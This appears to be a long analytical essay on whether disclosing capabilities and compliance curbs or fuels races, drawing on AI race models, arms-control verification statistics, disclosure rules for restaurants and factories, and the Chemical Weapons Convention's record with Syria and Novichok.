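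In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Luck weakens the incentive to cut corners most in close races, where public information causes harm, because a tiny gain in speed no longer decides the outcome. Publicity about capabilities therefore increases the danger only when small leads nearly settle the race and the competitors badly want to beat each other. It reduces the danger when success depends largely on luck, as it often does early in a technology's development.

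The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give are less convincing than their model. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles in the late 1950s without proving that it had them, and the United States, fearing that it was far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the Americans knew they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The model implies that a leader who knows its lead is large can relax, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. They also cite South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking a race, but few of its neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known.

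### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

In both models, competitors choose once and can't respond to what the others do. In two 2026 papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can watch each other over time, and openness looks better as a result.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose how fast to develop their technology, from a standstill to full speed. Knowledge of how to make the technology safe advances at its own steady pace and sets a safety threshold. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays level with the threshold, but above it there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm can advance in step with the threshold as long as the other does, and race if the other pulls ahead. But firms develop new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can race in secret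 during that delay.

Suppose that racing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, that a rival's racing lowers it at a rate of 0.3, and that the firm discounts the future at 0.3. Let the threshold move at half of full speed, and let the risk of disaster above it be 0.15 a year. These numbers are invented, but with them the formulas are easy to solve. If both firms keep to the threshold, each can expect a future worth five times its current annual profit. A firm that breaks away can expect

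10 − 6 × exp(−0.1 × L)

where L is the delay in years before its rival finds out. With a delay of one year this is about 4.6, so breaking away doesn't pay. With a delay of three years it is about 5.6, and it does. The restraint holds only if the delay is at most about 1.8 years.

Shortening the delay matters only when the risk is in a middle range. In this example, if the risk above the threshold is less than 0.1 a year, the firms can't sustain restraint however open they are, because racing is worth more to them. If it is more than 0.25, restraint is possible however long the delay. Between those values, restraint is possible only if the delay is short enough. Even then, racing remains an equilibrium, so two firms that expect each other to race will do so. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the firms, such as the AI testing organisation METR, could shorten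 the delay.

These models assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real firms disagree about that, and without some agreement on the threshold, a report of what a rival has built can't show that the rival has crossed it.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm develops at a constant speed until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the delays are long enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind while the danger continued. Fast enough detection prevents this, but not every increase in speed helps. When each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, somewhat faster news means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news travels faster still.

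Limited experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their rivals' conduct. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps forward instead of one and paid more right away, but it raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. By one estimate, the odds were about 80 per cent higher for players who were level in the race. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant only in some analyses. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed. They also gave every group the same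 information about rivals, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the opponent's choices would have led people to choose more safely.

### Disclosing compliance and disclosing position

The race models and the inspection models are compatible because they are about different kinds of information. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors find out whether a state has kept to a limit. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how far ahead or behind they are, and since nothing limits them, they can use that information only to decide how much risk to take.

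The same fact can show whether a limit is holding or who is ahead in a race. Suppose a treaty allows two navies ten submarines each, and one learns that the other has nine. It then knows that the treaty is holding. Without a treaty, it knows that ten would put it ahead. An AI company likewise discloses its position when it announces what its latest model can do and no agreed limit exists. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also observe each other's capabilities, but each can compare them with a set pace and has a response ready if the other exceeds it. The pace doesn't have to be law, but the firms have to agree on it. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate because inspectors who check a limit may also learn about position, which is the source of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

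The violations Carnegie and Carson study fall between the two cases. News that a neighbour has broken a ban is about compliance, but if nobody can make the neighbour stop, it is also about the neighbour's position relative to other states, which may then react as they would in a race.

Fear of a rival's response can deter a violation. Once a violation has happened and nobody can reverse it, a neighbour that arms in response only adds another violator. An enforcer may prevent that by hiding the violation, but a government that expects the enforcer to hide its programme is less deterred from starting one. An inspectorate that must report everything it finds keeps the deterrent, but it will sometimes have to announce a violation that nobody can undo.

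## Statistics on arms treaties and on companies required to publish

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that states will often refuse inspections even when both sides would gain from a deal. One way to see how often is to count the treaties that include inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, the centre brought together about 60 professionals, junior researchers and students to work on the database for two days. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by one of the teams (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight.

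At the highest level, an independent body such as the IAEA has the right to visit states and confirm what they report. One level down, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Below that, parties can raise concerns with each other but have no binding way to settle them. The lowest level has no oversight, and it is the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

The team's headline claim that 40 per cent of regulated weapons have no oversight goes too far. They counted agreements, so a pledge by a few neighbours weighs as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Spies and newspapers can also monitor a treaty that has no inspectors, as they did with the interwar limits on battleships.

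Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Wan and colleagues conclude that verified compliance has been dying for thirty years. That is a fair description of new treaties, but a count of new treaties leaves out the inspections that governments have meanwhile extended under an old one. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets its inspectors look for nuclear work a state has not declared. By the end of 2024, 137 states had brought one into force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

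### Scoring treaties on paper

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues at the same event, gives 31 agreements a verification score from 0 to 100 based on six features. The number of checking mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2. Two more features each have a weight of 1.5: whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them, and how many stages of the weapon's life the checks cover. The inspectors' independence and whether the treaty provides for national technical means count for less. Users can change the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking changes, which is sensible because no set of weights is objectively correct.

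| Agreement | Score | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Ran until it expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.7 | Collapsed in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | 48.8 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies | 36.5 | The United States and Russia left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | Still in force, despite Soviet cheating |
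| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | Still in force |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the seabed) | 13.8 | Still in force |

The table shows that a treaty's score, which measures its design, reveals little about its effect. The four agreements with the highest scores have all expired or broken down, while the three with the lowest remain in force. This does not mean that verification makes treaties fail. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles before it ended, and the ban on putting nuclear weapons on the seabed was easy to keep because few governments ever wanted to do so.

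The team found that governments check dangerous weapons more closely on average, with a gap of about 14 points between treaties it classed as high-risk and those it classed as low-risk. But the exceptions led it to conclude that politics explains more than danger does. American and Soviet negotiators each had the incentive and the power to demand thorough checks from the other, and treaties with many members tend to have weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

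### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce weapons programmes?

To measure a treaty's effect, researchers have to compare how states behaved with and without it. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 13 statistical studies that tried this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

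All of them face the selection problem, which is that states with no interest in the bomb tend to join more readily. But some members may have wanted the bomb and joined under pressure from allies, and others may have joined under one government and regretted it under the next. CSIS points out that if the regretful government expelled the inspectors, it would reveal its plans to the countries most likely to stop it. The treaty restrains such a state, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from one that was never interested.

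In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with this. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar. In the invented example from the first section, where 20 of 100 states want a weapon and five of those join, this means comparing the five with the 15 that stayed out. All 20 build the weapon, so the comparison correctly shows that the treaty had no effect.

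With real countries, Fuhrmann and Lupu did find an effect. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member, about one-sixth as high.

The method works only as far as researchers can observe what makes a state want the bomb, and a state that wants one has every reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Their study is therefore the best statistical evidence that the treaty reduced proliferation, though uncertainty about when secret programmes started and stopped affects it as much as the others. Treaty members accept a ban and inspections and get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the study can't separate the effects of the three.

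### Inspections and known violations

Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, comes closer to studying inspections themselves. He recorded whether each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, had a nuclear weapons programme in each year from 1968 to 2010. That gave up to 5,662 country-years, though only nine states had a programme while they were members. He estimated how the chance of a programme varied with the share of members that had accepted full inspections, allowing for factors such as wealth, recent wars, nuclear-armed allies and type of government.

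Programmes were rarer when more members had accepted inspections. In Kaplow's model with all of these controls, each extra percentage point of members under full inspection is associated with about 35 per cent lower odds of a programme. Programmes were more common when more members had a small quantities protocol, which excuses states that declare little nuclear material from most checks. The IAEA originally had no way to verify that a state qualified.

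These estimates are too large to take literally, since they imply that ten extra percentage points would cut the odds by about 99 per cent. Every member has the same figure for inspection coverage in a given year, so the evidence comes from 43 years instead of thousands of independent cases. Anything else that changed over those years, including the end of the Cold War, could account for part of the pattern. Kaplow argues that any bias runs the other way, because violations may lead to more inspections just as crime leads to more police. That is a good answer to the concern about reverse causation, but it doesn't address the other changes over the same period.

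Kaplow mainly wanted to know whether violations spread, as Carnegie and Carson's model predicts. He found that when the number of members with weapons programmes had risen by one over three years, the odds that a given member had a programme roughly doubled. This relationship appeared only once about a quarter of members allowed inspections. Kaplow's explanation is that a clean record isn't reassuring if cheating would have gone unnoticed, whereas good inspections make both clean and bad records informative. In the 1990s, after South Africa gave up its bombs and Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes, no country started a new programme.

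This is weaker evidence that publicity spreads violations than it looks. Kaplow dates programmes from when they began, not from when other governments learned of them. He counts Libya as a violator from 1970, although it disclosed its programme only in 2003, and Syria from 2001, although an Israeli air strike exposed its reactor in 2007. Governments could not have lost faith in the treaty over programmes they had not heard of. As Kaplow describes the measure, a country's own new programme also adds to the count, which would produce some association even if countries ignored one another.

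The Additional Protocol is even harder to evaluate. It has existed only since 1997, and Kaplow's data contain very few new programmes after that date. He therefore left it out of his main analysis, and adding it hardly changed his results. Joining is also voluntary, and a government with a secret plant has good reason not to sign, so comparing states with and without the protocol would again run into the selection problem.

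Counting programmes also treats those that inspectors caught the same as those they missed. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty should get credit for detection, and that in North Korea's case the inspectors' findings made UN action and a 1994 agreement with the United States possible. Detection helped other governments respond, but North Korea still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

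### Satellites and surprise attacks

Reconnaissance satellites let researchers study exposure without the selection problem of a treaty, because states don't choose whether to be observed. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, found that between 1950 and 2010, disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely between two states when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was strongest when both did.

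Early and Gartzke attribute this to the loss of surprise. A large invasion requires a build-up that satellites can photograph, and the attacker knows it is being watched. Unlike a human spy, a satellite keeps working after everyone knows about it, so its owner can show other governments the pictures. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they say the result holds after accounting for military power, distance, alliances and rivalries. But countries do not launch satellites at random. Most of the early owners also had nuclear weapons, which discourage large attacks for other reasons, and a statistical study can only partly separate the two effects.

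In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that the lack of surprise could make President Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the following month. Writing for 360info afterwards, they noted that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as security cameras don't stop every crime. One failure does not refute a statistical tendency. The satellite pictures were still useful. Western governments used them to rally support for sanctions, and Ukrainian units needed to know where Russian tanks were before they could attack them.

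### Restaurant hygiene grades

Rules that make companies publish information are easier to study than treaties because they apply to thousands of businesses from a known date, often with similar businesses nearby that are not covered. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display in their windows, showing the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. They concluded that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the fall, so restaurants had apparently improved their hygiene too.

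The figure became one of the best-known results in favour of disclosure and influenced many policies. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that the result did not hold. Jin and Leslie had used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues expanded the hospital records more than fivefold to cover 1983 to 2009, and added records of illnesses that doctors must report (*The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, another version of the study). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen back afterwards with or without the grade cards.

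Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. But they reported that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which is possible, since a chain might raise its standards everywhere. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, challenged the idea that the cards had cut illness by a fifth across the whole region. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, because it accounts for the same regional pattern without requiring restaurants to respond to cards they didn't have to display.

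The reanalysis leaves open whether restaurants became cleaner at all. Higher inspection scores are not conclusive, because inspectors may be more lenient when a restaurant would lose its A with one more point off. The evidence that customers respond is better. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another. The same scores had more effect when they were more visible to customers choosing where to eat.

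Voluntary publication gives customers a more confusing picture. From 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to post their grades online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues) found that restaurants posted grades for only 58 per cent of inspections. Those with bad grades posted less often, but among those with an A, the better restaurants posted less often than the worse ones, perhaps because a restaurant with a strong reputation gains little from advertising its hygiene. A customer who sees no grade therefore can't tell whether the restaurant did badly or chose not to post a good grade.

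### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987 American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release into the air, water and soil. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covered 581 chemicals by 2007, according to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so it relies almost entirely on disclosure.

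ENR's *EPA Data Says Industrial Toxin Release is Down* gives a 57 per cent fall in reported toxic releases to the air between 2007 and 2017, citing an EPA analysis of nearly 22,000 plants. But plants had already been reporting for 20 years by 2007, and the largest part of the fall came from electric utilities. In those years utilities were replacing coal with cheap natural gas, and the EPA set limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from their plants. Publication may have contributed, but the national total can't show how much.

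The totals are also hard to compare over time. The law lets plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and changes in the rules alter what they have to report. In 2001 the EPA lowered the threshold for reporting lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, so more plants began reporting even if their releases had not risen. Bui notes in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* that national figures understate the reduction in releases since 1987 because the inventory has grown to cover more industries and chemicals. The Mercatus Center, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, complained that the EPA was claiming success without evaluating the programme's real impact.

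In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui examined why individual petroleum refineries' reported toxic releases fell. She concluded that people had overstated the effect of disclosure and underestimated the effect of ordinary limits on non-toxic pollutants, which also reduced toxic releases. Where the Toxics Release Inventory did cause refineries to clean up, the most probable reason was that state and local governments used the data. A family living beside a refinery can't move away or stop buying petrol as easily as a diner can choose another restaurant, but a state government can use the figures to decide which refinery to regulate.

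## Chemical weapons: a ban with declarations and inspectors

Like the Toxics Release Inventory, the Chemical Weapons Convention makes chemical plants report on their activities, but it also bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to check the reports. In the nearly thirty years it has been in force, most members have declared honestly and at least two, Syria and Libya, have not, so its history shows what inspectors can do about both true and false declarations.

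### Gas before the convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but required no reports. Many governments ratified it on condition that they could reply in kind, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first, and governments kept stocks to back it up. The main European powers had plenty of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other's armies on any scale, probably because they feared retaliation. The promise gave much less protection to countries that couldn't retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries belonged to the protocol, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. UN investigators confirmed Iraq's attacks from 1984 onwards, and the Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it.

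The United States and the Soviet Union held by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons during the Cold War, and each knew little about the other's. Some Western estimates of the Soviet stock reached several hundred thousand tonnes. In 1987 the United States, citing the Soviet threat, resumed production after an 18-year pause.

At a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other the size of their chemical weapons stocks and to let each other's experts visit some of their sites. The Soviet Union reported about 40,000 tonnes and the United States a little under 30,000. In June 1990 they agreed to stop production and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. That agreement never came into force, partly because talks on a worldwide ban overtook it, but American production did stop.

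With the Cold War ending, both governments might have cut their stocks even without exchanging data. Still, it is easier to bargain with a rival known to have 40,000 tonnes than with one that may have ten times as much. The exchange covered only existing stocks, and Moscow did not mention the new nerve agents that a Soviet institute was developing.

### How the convention works

Every new member of the convention files a declaration. Most of its other provisions exist because any country with a chemical industry could make new weapons.

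The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest ingredients, which have almost no other use. A country may keep at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Companies that handle more than a set amount report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. Governments also declare thousands of other plants that make organic chemicals in bulk.

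OPCW inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. They check that each plant does what its government has declared and makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. With several thousand plants to cover, many go a decade or more between visits. These inspections cover only declared plants, so they would not find a secret factory.

The schedules determine what companies report, but whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Chlorine appears in no schedule, yet it becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops it on a town, so a government can break the ban with a substance it never had to list.

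To find secret factories, the treaty's drafters created the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member governments, can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected government can't refuse, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see. It must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In the meantime, it has to record the vehicles that leave the site.

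No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that did so would have to present evidence, which might expose a spy, and if the inspectors found nothing, the suspect could claim that they had cleared it. The suspect might also demand an inspection in return. The 1998 American act that put the convention into effect lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which reflects the same worry about secrets as Coe and Vaynman's model. Members with suspicions have preferred to ask questions privately or make public accusations. The power to demand an inspection can still deter cheating, but a government planning to cheat now has some reason to think that nobody will use it.

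### The declared stocks

Eight countries declared chemical weapons, 72,304 tonnes in all, and by July 2023 they had destroyed them all. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished in 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 tonnes and destroyed the last of them at a plant in Kentucky. Both missed the treaty's final 2012 deadline by years. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were running and measured what went in, so other members did not have to rely on the owners' tallies.

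The declarations probably made little difference to the American decision to disarm. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old stock in 1985, when many of the weapons were leaking or did not fit any gun still in service, and the first full-scale plant started work in 1990. The case for disclosure is stronger in Russia, which lacked the money to destroy its stock and relied on foreign governments for part of it. Donors needed to know what was in the bunkers before they paid for plants. The US Congress blocked funds for the largest American-backed plant for several years and required, among other conditions, a full and accurate Russian account of the stock before releasing them.

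Declarations also had different results in two states with smaller stockpiles. Albanian officials found about 16 tonnes of forgotten agent in a Cold War bunker and reported it in 2003. Four years later Albania became the first country to finish destroying its stock. Libya declared chemical weapons in 2004, when Muammar Gaddafi was seeking better relations with the West. After he fell in 2011, the new government reported several hundred shells filled with mustard gas that he had withheld and that inspectors working in Libya had not found.

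### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026). The United States prepared to bomb Syria. To avert the strikes, the government of Bashar al-Assad agreed, under American and Russian pressure, to disclose and hand over its chemical weapons (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026). The Security Council made the deal binding in Resolution 2118 and promised enforcement measures if Syria broke it.

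Syria's government declared 26 locations and 27 production facilities. By mid-2014, during the civil war, foreign ships had carried away 1,308 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that all of those chemicals have since been destroyed and that inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every declared production facility.

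Syria's declaration was false, and inspectors suspected this early on. From 2014 they compared it with what they saw and sampled, and raised 26 issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. They resolved seven over the next decade. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* notes that the Assad government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying them. The rule that let Albania report its forgotten bunker also lets a dishonest government admit only what inspectors have already found.

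The attacks also continued. The OPCW concluded that on 1 October 2016 a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine near a hospital in Kafr Zeita, injuring at least 35 people. In March 2017 the air force attacked Al-Lataminah three times, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) also lists a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. Syria and its ally Russia repeatedly denied that the army used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

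The sarin attacks also cast doubt on Syria's declaration, because a government that had given up its whole stock in 2014 could not have used sarin in 2017 without making or acquiring more. The Executive Council drew that conclusion in July 2020 and gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Al-Lataminah and everything else it held, and to settle the open questions. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* reports that the Assad government did none of this, and that in April 2021 the OPCW's members took away Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. Syria kept its membership and all its obligations, but according to Newsday no member had been penalised this way before.

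Losing those votes mattered little to a government fighting for its survival. Stronger penalties would have needed the approval of the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. In late 2017 Russia used it to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had been naming those responsible for the attacks. The United States bombed Syrian targets after the Khan Shaykhun attack, but this did not deter the government from attacking Douma a year later, after which the United States bombed again.

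Investigators were also slow to name those responsible. The OPCW published its finding on Al-Lataminah three years after the attacks. It published its finding on Kafr Zeita in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack there, when the government responsible no longer existed.

### After the Assad government fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. They now had information on more than 100 locations, beyond the 26 Assad had declared, that might have been part of the programme. From March 2025 the inspectors took samples and interviewed scientists who had worked on it. By September they had found traces of nerve agent at one site, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (United Nations, *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*).

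Even a willing government can lose evidence. In August 2025 former Syrian experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo. Because the area was dangerous, the inspectors did not get there until late January 2026. They found the cylinders gone and more than a dozen large storage containers emptied. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a local scrapyard. The army opened an investigation. In March, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the OPCW had to withdraw its staff for several weeks.

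When they returned in May, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type that had struck Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame before investigating properly, but the new Syrian government accepted the findings. On 15 June it amended its inherited declaration to add one production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and an ingredient for nerve agents.

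On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria had not met the condition set in 2021 of completing everything the Council had demanded, and 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The Council could still act because the OPCW's members had decided the previous November to let it take progress into account, while specifying that their decision set no precedent.

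This arguably weakened the standard, since the next suspended government can also ask for credit for progress. But the alternative was to keep punishing the new government for its predecessor's lies while it was correcting them. Iraq's experience in the 1990s suggests that this can discourage cooperation, because Saddam Hussein concluded that sanctions would continue whatever he revealed. A precise condition may also have been impossible to meet. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

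In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs. At the Security Council's meeting on 3 September, the UN's disarmament chief said this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syria had 18 suspects in custody and was preparing a first court hearing. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents, but its foreign minister, quoted by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, said the obstacles included landmines and the old government's hiding or destruction of records. In November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

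Disclosure clearly reduced Syria's stockpile. The Assad government gave up 1,308 tonnes of chemicals that it could have used or that armed groups, including Islamic State, could have seized. No later attack killed as many people as the one on Ghouta. Fear of American bombing may be part of the reason, but the smaller stockpile must also have limited what the Syrian air force could do.

Disclosure did not end the attacks. The government had kept enough hidden for more sarin attacks, and it could buy chlorine, which has many ordinary uses, at any time. Exposure also did not make the declaration more accurate than the government wanted. It took a change of government to do that, though the inspectors' ten years of unanswered questions gave the new government a place to start.

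### Novichok

Inspectors knew for years that Syria's declaration was wrong. Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s, was exposed before the convention existed, and governments did very little with the information.

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that ran the work. His job was to make sure foreign spies could not detect traces of it outside the institute, and he found that the institute was releasing dangerous amounts of chemicals. He also objected that his country was developing new weapons while negotiating a ban on them. In September 1992 he and a fellow chemist, Lev Fyodorov, described the programme in the newspaper Moscow News. Russian police arrested Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994, after scientists and human rights groups abroad took it up, and he later moved to the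 United States.

Negotiators in Geneva had finished the convention's text, including its schedules, about two weeks before the article appeared. Russia signed in January 1993. Its declaration covered about 40,000 tonnes of older weapons but not Novichok. The new agents were still illegal as weapons, but because they were missing from the schedules, companies did not have to report their specific ingredients and inspectors did not routinely look for them.

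Other governments had reasons to leave the gap. Adding a chemical to the schedules requires publishing its structure, which would help anyone who wanted to make it. Western governments also knew more than they said publicly. German newspapers reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample in the 1990s and shared what it learned with allies. After Mirzayanov published a book with the formulas in 2008, the US State Department told its diplomats, in a cable that later leaked, to avoid discussing the book. The OPCW's scientific advisers reported in 2013 that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

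This looks like the behaviour Carnegie and Carson predict, in which a well-informed government keeps quiet about a violation it can't reverse. The motive was a little different, since officials seem to have worried more that other governments would copy the weapon than that they would lose faith in the ban. Because of the silence, Russia faced no pressure to explain the programme, and most countries lacked the means to recognise the poison.

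In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. They survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself with the same poison from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. At Britain's request, the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity, but it has no evidence of its own about who used it. A British public inquiry into Sturgess's death concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

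The poisoning, unlike the 1992 article, led governments to list the Novichok agents. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed by consensus to add them to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal, and Russia made another. The changes took effect in June 2020. Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found an agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. Russia denied poisoning him, as it had denied the earlier poisoning.

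Russia has faced only mild diplomatic consequences. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that in November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, losing to Poland and Estonia. The war in Ukraine probably lost it more of those votes than Novichok did. Russia can still vote in the OPCW's annual conference, a right that Syria lost.

### Where the declarations led to restraint

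The cases do not fit neatly into the categories of restraint, racing and documentation only, partly because one disclosure could affect a stockpile and its use differently.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | No disclosure to judge. Governments mostly held back when the other side could retaliate. |
| US-Soviet exchange, 1989 | Restraint in production and stocks, though the end of the Cold War explains much of it. No effect on the secret Novichok work. |
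| Declared stocks under the convention | Restraint. Disclosure contributed most where outsiders paid for the destruction. |
| Syria, 2013 to 2024 | Restraint in the size of the stock. Documentation only for the attacks. |
| Syria since December 2024 | Restraint. The change of government came first, and inspectors then helped it find and destroy the weapons. |
| Novichok, 1992 to 2018 | Documentation only, and little even of that. |
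| Novichok since 2018 | A change in the rules, with no sign yet of a change in Russia's conduct. |

None of these disclosures set off an arms race. The closest thing to one was the American return to production in 1987, when the Soviet stock was secret and estimates of it were high. Disclosure may be less likely to start a race in chemical weapons than in other weapons. Most armies had concluded that gas was awkward to use against troops with masks, so a government that learned of a rival's stock could buy protective equipment instead of building a stock of its own.

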